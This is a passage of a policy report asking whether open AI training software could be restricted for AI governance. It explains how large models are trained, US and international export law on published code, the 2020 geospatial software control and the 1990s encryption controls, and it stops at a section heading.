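# Whether open training software can serve as a point of control for AI governance

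## What is open training software, and what would controlling it mean?

Training software is the code that runs the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model across many chips. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. This would take one chip centuries, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips, and training software keeps them working on the same model for weeks or months. Training software is open if anyone may download, use, change and share its source code.

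Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, which raises the question of whether they could also restrict open training software. A point of control is an input to AI development that an authority can withhold, license or monitor to affect who builds what. Whether open training software could be one depends first on what the software does.

### One training run, step by step

Apertus is a language model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, together with its training code. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on a national supercomputer. The run took about three months and used up to 4,096 GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculation. The training software was a fork (a modified copy) of Megatron-LM,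 which the chip designer Nvidia gives away.

The team first converted its text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and stored them in the format Megatron-LM uses. The resulting data took up 63 terabytes in about 2,800 files. The conversion took only about 60 hours of one server's time, but it strained the shared storage enough to interfere with other users' work.

Next the software has to cut up the model. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes, and training needs room for several more numbers per parameter. The H100, the Nvidia chip on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models, holds 80. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's account of that work, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), sets out four ways of dividing the job, and large runs combine them:

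- Tensor parallelism splits each table of parameters among several chips, so that every chip does part of every multiplication.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers of the model to different groups of chips, which hand on their results as on an assembly line.
- Data parallelism has different groups of chips work through different text at the same time.
- Context parallelism divides one long text among chips.

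Engineers choose among these methods based on how the GPUs are connected. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so they usually keep it inside one server. The Apertus team used four-way tensor parallelism, matching the four GPUs in each of its servers, and adjusted the data and pipeline splits during the run.

The training loop then starts. The chips predict the tokens in a batch of text (Meta's batches grew to 16 million tokens), measure the error and work backwards to find how each parameter should change. Groups of chips that process different text must combine their corrections before continuing. They exchange these through a communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL. Meta used its own fork, NCCLX, tuned to the delays in a very large network. Because the chips must wait for one another, one slow GPU can delay thousands.

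The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume. This matters on a shared supercomputer even when nothing breaks, because each job gets a limited time slot. The Apertus scripts saved a checkpoint shortly before the slot ran out, and the next job resumed from it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists 101 segments in the three main stages of the successor model's 70-billion-parameter run.

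Over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unplanned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unplanned ones. Staff had to intervene heavily only three times. Automation handled the rest, and the run spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Two years earlier, *OPT* (2022) reported at least 35 manual restarts in two months on only 992 GPUs, although that run also used Megatron-LM's code for splitting the model. The problem grows with the size of the cluster. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarts can consume most of a run's time above 100,000 GPUs, but it tested its own remedy only in simulation.

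### Counting the work: FLOP and utilisation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, and a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the loop described above. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

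6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Apertus has exactly these dimensions, and its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives the actual figure as 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule's estimate is slightly low because it omits some computation, mainly the comparison of tokens with one another. The estimate is also close for the largest Llama 3 model, where 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens give 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with Meta's stated budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

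How long a training run takes depends on the chips and on how well the software uses them. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a run turns into useful calculation. The review *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024) explains that they calculate MFU by comparing the tokens a system processes per second with the most it could process in theory.

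The Apertus training run used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP over a little more than 6 million GPU hours, or about 310 trillion operations per second per chip. The chip's nominal peak is 989 trillion, so average utilisation was a little under a third. Meta reached 38–43%, or about 400 trillion operations per second per chip. At Meta's speed, a single chip would need roughly 500 years to perform the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example.

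Utilisation figures from different projects need to be compared with care. The Apertus team reports 20–33% for its later 70-billion-parameter model, but a power cap on the Swiss machine keeps the chips from reaching their nominal peak. Utilisation also tends to fall when the same job is spread over more chips. In a test by Nvidia with a model the size of GPT-3 (about 175 billion parameters), utilisation fell from 47% on 96 GPUs to 42% on 4,608.

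Software accounts for a good part of these differences. *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu et al., 2024) added further improvements, including lower-precision arithmetic, to training set-ups that engineers had already optimised. These sped up training by 65% for a model with 8 billion parameters on 128 GPUs, by 13% for one with 70 billion on 256 and by 30% for one with 405 billion on 512. The main effect of worse software on a developer would be lower utilisation, which means a longer run or a smaller model on a fixed set of chips.

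### Who maintains the open frameworks

A handful of organisations, mostly American companies that sell chips, cloud services or products built on AI, produce the best-known open frameworks.

Nvidia maintains Megatron-LM and its core library, Megatron Core. According to the project's public repository, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, the company moved all development of the core library into the open in December 2025. Nvidia claims up to 47% utilisation on clusters of H100 chips and has benchmarked models of up to 462 billion parameters, though without training them to completion. In June 2026 it also released examples for training its own 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and recipes related to its record runs with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

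DeepSpeed began at Microsoft, which contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation. The foundation also oversees PyTorch, the general-purpose library that much AI code is built on, and describes its role as neutral governance (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). By the summer of 2026, the foundation hosted six projects, according to its *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*. One of them is Ray, which coordinates work across large clusters. Developers have recently used Ray in building models such as Composer 2.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

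TorchTitan comes from the PyTorch project, and its original authors worked mainly at Meta. PyTorch's *torchtitan* repository has a permissive licence. In November 2025, Nvidia's competitor AMD released a version tuned to its own chips. Google's counterpart is MaxText, which runs on GPUs like Nvidia's and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* presents MaxText as the flagship example in a larger set of tools, which includes separate components for compiling code and saving checkpoints.

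Companies give training software away mainly for commercial reasons. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that outside programmers improve the code for free, new employees arrive already knowing it, and free software helps to sell the products that go with it. Nvidia's free software, for example, helps it sell chips. Flynn compares general-purpose AI software to a machinist's shop, where people make specialised tools, and distinguishes it from finished applications, which their owners have good reason to protect from copying. Training software is general-purpose in this sense, so a government that restricted it would be acting against the interests of the firms that write it.

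### Code, methods, private improvements and skill

Policy discussions of "AI software" often run together four things that a restriction would affect very differently.

Source code is the text of the program, which is kept in a public repository. The methods behind it are ideas, such as how to split a table of parameters or in what order to run the stages of a pipeline. Researchers publish these methods in papers, and a competent programmer can write new code from a paper. PyTorch describes TorchTitan as a clean-room implementation of known techniques, meaning that its code was written afresh. *Arkios* (2026) explains how a small project trained an English–Nepali language model, but the developers keep the training program private. They wrote it themselves, on a target budget of $2,000 for the whole project. Their first attempt reached 3.1% utilisation on one chip, which rose to 43% after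 they found and fixed two hidden defects. They used a single server with eight GPUs, so this is weak evidence about clusters of thousands, where most of the trouble described above begins. Still, it makes it hard to treat the code and the knowledge of how to write it as one thing.

Private improvements are the changes a company makes for its own use. Meta trained Llama 3 with its own job scheduler, file system and fork of NCCL, which it described in outline. Some developers have released less than that. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* notes that OpenAI chose to share no details of the infrastructure it used to train GPT-3. Withdrawing the public code would not affect such in-house systems, and outsiders cannot say exactly how far ahead of the public frameworks they are.

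Running the system also takes skilled people. The Apertus team had Megatron-LM from the start but still met problems that the software did not solve. The researchers had chosen an unusual mathematical function for their model, and with some versions of the underlying software the run would not start. Engineers at the supercomputing centre traced the fault and wrote a replacement at the level of the chip's own instructions, which ran about 20% faster after further tuning. Early production runs varied widely in speed, for reasons that involved the GPU drivers, the operating system, the network and the storage all at once. Staff from Nvidia and from HPE, which built the machine, helped write the engineering paper. Coles and colleagues call the result a first for academia at this scale. The open code deserves part of the credit, but it is difficult to say how much, since the project also had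 an unusually large public supercomputer and specialists on hand.

### What a government might control, and to what end

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI, namely data, algorithms and compute, with human skill needed for all of them. They count source code among the algorithms. For the present question a slightly different division is more useful, because a government could try to act on each of these separately:

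- compute: the chips used for training and the number of calculations they perform;
- training software, as described above;
- data: the text and other material from which a model learns;
- model weights: the numbers a model has learned by the end of training, which are enough to run it when joined to simple code.

Weights are an output for the developer who trains a model but an input for anyone else who obtains them. Obtaining them is easy with an open-weight model because anyone may download its weights.

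Sastry and colleagues explain why compute attracts regulators by way of four properties, which can serve as a checklist for any input:

- Detectability: an authority can find out who has the input or is using it.
- Excludability: an authority or an owner can keep particular people from using it.
- Quantifiability: an authority can count it, and so set a threshold and check compliance.
- Supply chain concentration: few firms produce it, so a rule needs to bind only a few.

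Excludability is an obvious problem for published code, because copying it is free and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Later sections compare the four inputs on all four properties.

A control also needs a purpose, and two come up regularly. One is to slow a rival state. Flynn treats the lead that democratic countries hold in AI as a security asset and asks which export controls would preserve it against China. The other is to keep the number of capable developers small, where a capable developer is an organisation that can itself train a model near the current frontier. The idea is that a few developers are easier to supervise than many. Sastry and colleagues describe something close to this, which they call allocation, the ability to influence who builds AI systems, which ones they build, and when.

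The two purposes are easily confused because the same restriction may seem to serve both, but they need different tests. A restriction aimed at a rival state should be judged by how much later that state's best developer reaches a given level than the best developer at home, so delaying everybody equally gains nothing. The rival needs only one strong laboratory, and the state can pay to keep it going. A restriction meant to limit the number of developers should be judged by how many remain. This depends on the organisations that can only just afford a frontier run and would drop out if it became harder.

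Suppose that every developer who lost access to the open frameworks needed fifty good engineers for a year to replace them. A state-backed laboratory that had already spent billions on chips would hire the engineers and carry on, but a start-up might give up. The restriction would then do little to slow a state-backed rival, but it would limit the number of capable developers, perhaps by a good deal. An embargo on chips may do the opposite, setting one country back while the number of capable developers elsewhere continues to grow.

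The number of capable developers also depends on where one draws the line. The definition used here is relative to the frontier, which moves. The Apertus run did not make its team a capable developer in this sense, because it used less than a fifth of the compute that Meta had spent on Llama 3 a year earlier. If the concern is a particular dangerous ability, however, the threshold stays fixed, and the count should include every organisation that can reach it, even if the leaders have moved further ahead.

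Finally, the two purposes call for rules that cover different developers. To slow a rival, a government would want its own and its allies' companies to keep the software. To limit the number of capable developers, it would also have to restrict some of those companies, which an export rule is not designed to do.

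## Does export law reach training software that has been published?

Export law does not reach published training software in the United States, where most of the well-known frameworks come from. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the EAR, has excluded software that anyone may obtain and pass on. Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and TorchTitan fit that description, so the EAR require no licence when a laboratory in Beijing downloads them.

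BIS created the exclusion for published software by regulation and has already made two exceptions to it. A government that wanted to control open training software would first have to amend the exclusion's wording.

### What counts as published

An exporter first has to establish whether an item is "subject to the EAR", as most American products are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with controlled American parts, software or technology. Items outside that scope carry no obligations under the EAR. Whether an item within that scope needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS lists items with specific restrictions on its Commerce Control List. Items subject to the EAR but not on the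 list are labelled EAR99, and most can go to most countries without a licence.

Published software is outside the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, treats unclassified software or technology as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The EAR define "technology" as information for developing, producing or using something, so a published paper on how to split a model among chips is treated the same way as published code.

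The rule gives five examples of how publication happens:

- subscriptions open to any individual who wants the material;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on internet sites available to the public;
- sending a manuscript, algorithm, dataset or similar work to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research or conference organisers, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it.

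A public code repository is a posting on a public internet site, so the code in it counts as published. The wording sets no conditions on how many people have downloaded the code, where they live or what the code can do. The repository may also charge for access, provided that anyone may subscribe.

Open-source licences attach conditions to how people pass the code on, but leave them free to do it. *Milling the F/LOSS* (Zeitouni, 2021), a law-journal study of export controls on free and open-source software, lists the terms these licences share. They guarantee free distribution, require the source code to be distributed with the product, allow changes, and forbid discrimination against any person, group or field of use. Some add a "copyleft" clause, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. A licence that let users run the code but not share it would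 fail the test, even if the download cost nothing.

Zeitouni argues that regulators have in effect labelled public software as no threat to national security, whatever a particular program can do. That may overstate their view, since they could think some public code is dangerous and still see no point in requiring a licence for code everybody already has. BIS kept the exclusion even when it regulated AI directly. Its January 2025 control on the weights of the most advanced models, which it has since withdrawn, did not cover published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

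### The exceptions for encryption and firearms

Encryption software on the Commerce Control List stays subject to the EAR even after publication, unless its source code meets separate criteria in section 742.15(b). This exception dates from the disputes of the 1990s, which the next section covers. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's scope rules, a printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code on a CD-ROM is subject to it. The exception does not apply to training software, which is not designed for encryption.

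The firearms exception covers files posted online that contain software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver. The files must be in an electronic format such as G-code and "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. BIS limited the exception to files that a machine can turn into a weapon with little further human skill, so an essay on gunsmithing still counts as published.

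Like these exceptions, a control on open training software would be a paragraph in section 734.7 naming a kind of software that stays subject to the EAR even though it is public. BIS could probably write one quickly. BIS explains in its introduction to the scope rules that they record how far it has used its legal authority and do not define the limits of that authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, also exempts BIS from the usual duty to invite comments before a rule takes effect. The encryption cases bear on whether the courts would accept such a paragraph.

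The firearms wording would be hard to adapt to training software, however. A G-code file for a receiver is used to make only that part, whereas the same training software can produce a translation tool, a chatbot or a model that helps with cyberattacks.

### Research on its way to publication

Much training software begins as research, and for months it exists only on the researchers' own machines. Even before publication, section 734.8 excludes this software from the EAR if it arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

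A university group working on a faster way to exchange corrections between GPUs can therefore share its draft code with a colleague in Shanghai before the paper appears. A sponsor may first review the draft to check that it reveals none of the sponsor's own secrets, or to protect a patent if this causes only a temporary delay. If the sponsor can forbid publication for other reasons, the group loses the exclusion until the restriction ends. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so software already subject to the EAR remains subject to them when a company lends it to a university.

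A company laboratory can lose the exclusion if the company decides to keep a result proprietary. The Bureau of Industry and Security then treats the software as subject to the EAR, provided it is otherwise within the regulations' scope. A manager's decision not to release a file can therefore bring it under export law, even though the file itself has not changed.

Under a separate exclusion for teaching, information and software that an academic institution releases in a catalogue course or its associated laboratory are not subject to the EAR. A listed course on training large models is therefore open to foreign students.

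### What the EAR still reach

Private code is the largest category. No entry on the Commerce Control List names software for training large models, so a company's in-house system would most likely count as EAR99. The company could send it to a subsidiary in Germany without a licence, but would need one to send it to an embargoed country or to most customers on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements.

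BIS can also tighten the rules for one company's private software almost immediately, as it did with AI models in June 2026. On 12 June it sent the developer Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the recipient alone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for certain named organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos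 But Major Questions Remain*.

The letter was based on a provision of the 2018 Act about emerging technologies and an EAR section about military intelligence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Neither is specific to models, so BIS could presumably send Nvidia a similar letter about an unreleased version of Megatron Core. It is less clear that the letter could lawfully stop Nvidia from publishing that version, and after publication the letter would no longer restrict anything.

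The EAR also regulate some activities, not only the items people ship. Under section 734.5, BIS controls activities of "US persons" anywhere in the world that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and certain military-intelligence uses and users. BIS can also issue orders that bar particular people or companies from taking part in exports. Because these rules apply to people and companies, they can apply even if the only software involved is free to download. Other agencies have separate rules, including the Treasury's sanctions and the State Department's arms regulations.

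### Four cases

Nvidia posts Megatron-LM on a public site under a licence that lets anyone copy it, so the software counts as published under the EAR. A company on the Entity List may download it, and Nvidia needs no export licence under the EAR to make it available.

If an American company rewrites the parts of Megatron-LM that move data between chips and keeps the result private, the new version is subject to the EAR, probably as EAR99, even though the original code remains published. Giving the new source code to a foreign engineer in the company's California office can count as an export. By the wording of section 734.7, the company could take the new version out of the EAR by posting it publicly, because the definition of "published" depends on what the public can now obtain, regardless of how BIS classified the software before.

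A Chinese company's private fork, by contrast, should be outside the EAR no matter how much of it Nvidia wrote, unless the company adds controlled material. The original code was published, so it is not controlled American content, and the changes are Chinese. This is one reason why a control on future versions would do little to restrict developers who already have a working copy.

A developer worried about misuse might release its training software only to laboratories it has vetted, on condition that they do not share it. That software is not published, because the public cannot get it and the recipients cannot pass it on. Every transfer to a foreign laboratory is therefore an export that the developer has to check, which it could have avoided by making the code public. A form that asks for a name and an email address but admits everybody is closer to an open subscription, as long as users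 may redistribute what they download.

An American engineer might accept a contract to get Megatron-LM running on a cluster owned by an Entity List company. The EAR does not cover the code or anything she explains from published manuals and papers. But if she shares her former employer's unpublished settings or fault-finding methods, she is exporting technology subject to the EAR, and the customer's Entity List status then matters. If the cluster serves a weapons programme or a military-intelligence agency, the rules on US persons can forbid her work even if she shares nothing secret. Treasury sanctions may also forbid it.

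Export law can therefore restrict expert help more easily than it can restrict the published code. Having the code does not remove the need for such help, as the Apertus run showed. Restricting that help would not require changing the definition of "published", but a restricted customer can still hire engineers who are not US persons.

### The 2020 control on software that trains neural networks

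The United States has placed an export control on software for training neural networks once, and it was much narrower than a control on frameworks such as Megatron-LM would be. On 6 January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences to export a type of program that teaches a network to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) gave this software the classification number 0D521.

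The number belongs to a series that BIS created in 2012 for temporary classifications. With the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, BIS can use it for an item that is not yet on the control list but may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that BIS wants to control for foreign policy reasons. An entry lasts one year. BIS may extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has meanwhile proposed an international control. Any extension beyond three years needs a formal finding by the responsible under secretary. Without that finding, the item returns to EAR99.

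The control covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of measured points that together describe a surface). The software had to do all four of these things:

1. provide a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and so extracts examples that do and do not show the object of interest;
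2. even out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the examples that show it;
3. train the network on both kinds of example to detect the object;
4. use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

The rule took effect the day it was published, with two months for comments. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS judged applications case by case. The only licence exception was for certain transfers by or to the US government. WSGR, an American law firm, advised that showing the source code to foreign nationals other than Canadians also required a licence. It added that separate programs could fall under the control if together they met all four criteria.

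The control had two large gaps. First, according to Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, written for the laboratory's staff, it covered the software but not the knowledge needed to develop or use it. A foreign programmer could therefore still learn the method from an American one and write the program again. Second, it applied only to items subject to the EAR. BIS amended the table of temporary controls but not section 734.7, so an open-source program that met all four criteria would still have counted as published and fallen outside the control.

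Dave Aitel, founder of the security company Immunity, thought the control would achieve little. His *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* pointed out that the rule would not cover the same code base if it were used for medical images or 3D games. In his view, the first three criteria described almost any machine learning project, and only the matching of rotational patterns was at all special. He also objected that the rule contained no threshold of any kind, whereas a rule on chips can allow exports at 15 nanometres and forbid them at 7. Instead, it defined the software largely by what people would use it for. He argued that such a control loses its value as the technology becomes more widely useful.

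SPIE, a professional society for optics and photonics, feared the rule would cover too much. Its *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* noted that BIS had not defined "geospatial imagery", "deep convolutional neural network", "rotational normalization" or "rotational pattern". Cars that map roads also collect images and point clouds tied to a location, so a broad reading could include software for autonomous vehicles. SPIE also saw evidence that countries outside the international control system were making similar or better software.

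Both complaints arise because the control defines general code by its purpose. A company could avoid the control by designing its product for hospitals, and a carmaker could fall under it by accident. The problem is worse for large-scale training software, because nothing in Megatron-LM's code shows a particular purpose that a definition could use. Aitel's preference for numbers does not help much either. A rule might cover software able to coordinate more than, say, 1,000 chips, but the same framework runs on both small and very large clusters, and the size of the run depends on the chips.

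The international plan also failed to advance. The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. The group did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the control for a year in its *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). In 2021 the members held only limited meetings and did not discuss the proposal sufficiently. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) then extended the control until 6 January 2023, the end of the three years. This time BIS described the software as an emerging technology under the provision of the 2018 Act that it later invoked against Anthropic.

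The control then seems to have lapsed. BIS must publish any extension, and the official table, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gave January 2023 as the date for return to EAR99 when BIS updated it two years later. The entry was last amended by the extension of January 2022, and it is the same in a copy from June 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. Its presence there is little evidence that the control is still in force, since the table also lists an epoxy whose date passed in 2016. BIS does not appear to have announced or explained the end of the control, so the failure at Wassenaar is a likely but unconfirmed reason.

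### The Wassenaar Arrangement, the European Union and China

A US control on published code would be easier to evade if allied countries kept their own exclusions, as they now do. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement apply its lists through national law, and the European Union adopts the dual-use list in a regulation that binds all its member states. Both the Wassenaar and EU lists exempt software "in the public domain", which means much the same as "published" in the EAR. Under the EU list, copyright restrictions also do not remove software from the public domain, which matters for open-source code because its licences rely on copyright.

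Private training software would mostly fall outside these lists too. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Kolja Brockmann writes that software is controlled if a list describes it by its technical features, or if its makers have "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using another controlled item. He adds that technology is controlled only if it is "required" for such an item to reach the performance that makes the item controlled.

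Suppose a government places export controls on a missile targeting system that contains an image-recognition model. A model trained for that system on labelled pictures of military vehicles could well meet one of the tests. The general training code could not easily do so, because it would work equally well for training a model to recognise garden birds. Brockmann likewise concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms in most cases have too broad a range of uses to meet the "required" test, even if the finished model is controlled. Training data can come closer to meeting it, since people select and label data for a particular purpose.

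States interpret "specially designed" more or less strictly, so the same software may be controlled in one country but not in another. Enforcement is also difficult. Code transfers involve no physical shipment for customs officers to inspect, so authorities depend on audits and digital forensics to prove that one took place. Some researchers may not know that they legally count as exporters.

"Catch-all" controls let governments restrict unlisted software and technology that is going to a programme for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or to a military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. A European company that adapted its private training software for such a customer would need a licence. It is less clear whether the controls reach public software, because the public-domain exemption is part of the lists and the catch-all controls apply to items that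 are not on them. In practice, a government would have trouble applying them to a download, because the person who posts the code does not know who will take it.

Brockmann would like governments to state which uses of AI trigger export controls, and to consider adding particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to control lists. He does not propose controlling general training code, and he warns that controlling all widely applicable data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

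China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and keeps its own catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In August 2020 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology added several kinds of AI, including speech synthesis, voice-driven interfaces and content recommendation based on analysis of user data. Many observers connected the last addition with American pressure on ByteDance to sell TikTok. The additions are applications and do not include software for training large models. However, the catalogue's entries are broad and Chinese officials have wide discretion in interpreting them, so a company with valuable private training software could not be certain that it was free to export that software.

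### Bills in the US Congress

Congress could override the EAR's definition by statute, and members have proposed bills that come close to doing so. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model. The bill would have banned importing AI "technology or intellectual property" from China, exporting it to China, and conducting AI research with Chinese institutions.

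Those words are broad enough to cover source code. The ban would have been in a separate statute, so the exclusion in section 734.7 would not automatically have applied to it. A company with a public repository might then have had to block Chinese visitors or take the code down, and American developers might have had to stop using DeepSeek's published tools. The bill has not become law.

The more targeted ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill of May 2024, would have amended the Export Control Reform Act to let the Commerce Department control exports of certain AI systems and require Americans to obtain licences for work connected with them. The bill defined those systems by dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Training software has no such ability until someone uses it to make a model, so the bill suited models far better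 than frameworks, although the licence requirement might have covered engineers who help to train a model. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 3, but the full House never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS pressed for the proposed Remote Access Security Act, a hardware bill that concerns foreign customers who rent computing power. BIS then issued its own rule on the subject in November 2026.

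## What happened when governments restricted other software?

In the 1990s the United States treated encryption source code on a public website as an export and required a licence for it. A control on open training software would have to treat that software the same way. The encryption policy collapsed in 2000. US authorities have also restricted gun designs, chip-design software and nuclear simulation codes. The chip-design restriction hurt its targets within weeks, but determined users found ways around most of the others.

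### Encryption, 1991 to 2000

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials classed it with weapons because foreign armies, terrorists and criminals could use it to hide their messages from US intelligence. Until 1996, exporters needed a State Department license under the arms rules for products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*.

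A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough that an attacker could try them all by the mid-1990s. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long, and trying every 128-bit key is infeasible. The control therefore had the kind of numerical threshold that Aitel found lacking in the 2020 rule on geospatial software, and an official could check a product against it by reading the specifications.

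Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, in June 1991. He recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he sent it to two friends to upload. One posted it on a network that peace activists used worldwide. The other posted it on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label was only advisory and had little effect on how Usenet spread the code, although Zimmermann had believed it controlled where the posting went. By September 1992, volunteers from several countries had helped him produce a second version in about ten foreign languages.

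US Customs began investigating soon afterwards. Markoff reported in *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* (1993) that a grand jury in San Jose had subpoenaed two publishers of the program. Zimmermann faced up to 51 months in prison, according to Arthur in *The Independent*. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 (Cipher, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996), so no court decided whether the upload had been an illegal export. The prosecutor gave no reason. He stressed that the law had not changed and advised anyone planning to put encryption on the internet to ask the State Department first, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

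According to Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, the National Security Agency (NSA) had also feared that the published source code would teach many people to write strong encryption of their own. Zimmermann heard this in 2004 from Robert Morris Sr., a retired NSA official, so the account is second-hand. The fear was reasonable, however, and it applies equally to training software, because someone who studies Megatron-LM can learn how to write a replacement.

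The rules also exempted printed source code, so PGP's makers published version 5.0 as a book in June 1997. It ran to 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Activists took the volumes to Norway and scanned them, and by mid-August the code was on a University of Oslo website. This route, which was lawful or at least arguably so, took about two months. A Dutch site had already posted the code without claiming that the export was legal, according to Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*.

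Companies could not ignore the rules so easily. One company's founder recalled hiring a team abroad to write the software, in an account reproduced by the blog Financial Cryptography (2008). Most of his competitors sold weakened versions to foreign customers. From late 1996, when the Commerce Department took over licensing civilian encryption, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a backup way to decrypt the data. Foreign customers and governments often took this to mean that all American encryption had a back door.

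Meanwhile, foreign firms were meeting demand that American exporters could not. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average as good as American ones. Brokat, a German company, benefited by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. A government advisory committee said it had half the European internet banking market.

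These numbers need some caution, partly because Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The team looked mainly for new products and rechecked only some of the old entries, so the total may include products that had left the market. Demand for encryption was also rising with the internet, and foreign companies would have entered the business even without US controls. The survey does show that foreign buyers had alternatives to US products.

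The controls did have some effect. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American companies still dominated the world software market, and that the rules may have discouraged them from building better security into general-purpose products. So the people who went without strong encryption for much of the 1990s were mostly foreign customers who used whatever came with their American software. Those who cared enough about encryption could get PGP for free or buy from a non-American company.

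In January 2000 the US government largely stopped restricting exports of publicly available encryption source code. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let Americans export this code without prior review if they first told the bureau (later BIS) where to find it, which they could do by emailing the web address. Exporters did not have to screen downloads, could help foreigners work with the code, and were not responsible if somebody in an embargoed country downloaded it. BIS later removed most published, ready-to-run encryption software from its rules. Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software* quotes BIS's explanation that any user can download such software once it is public.

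### Bernstein and Junger

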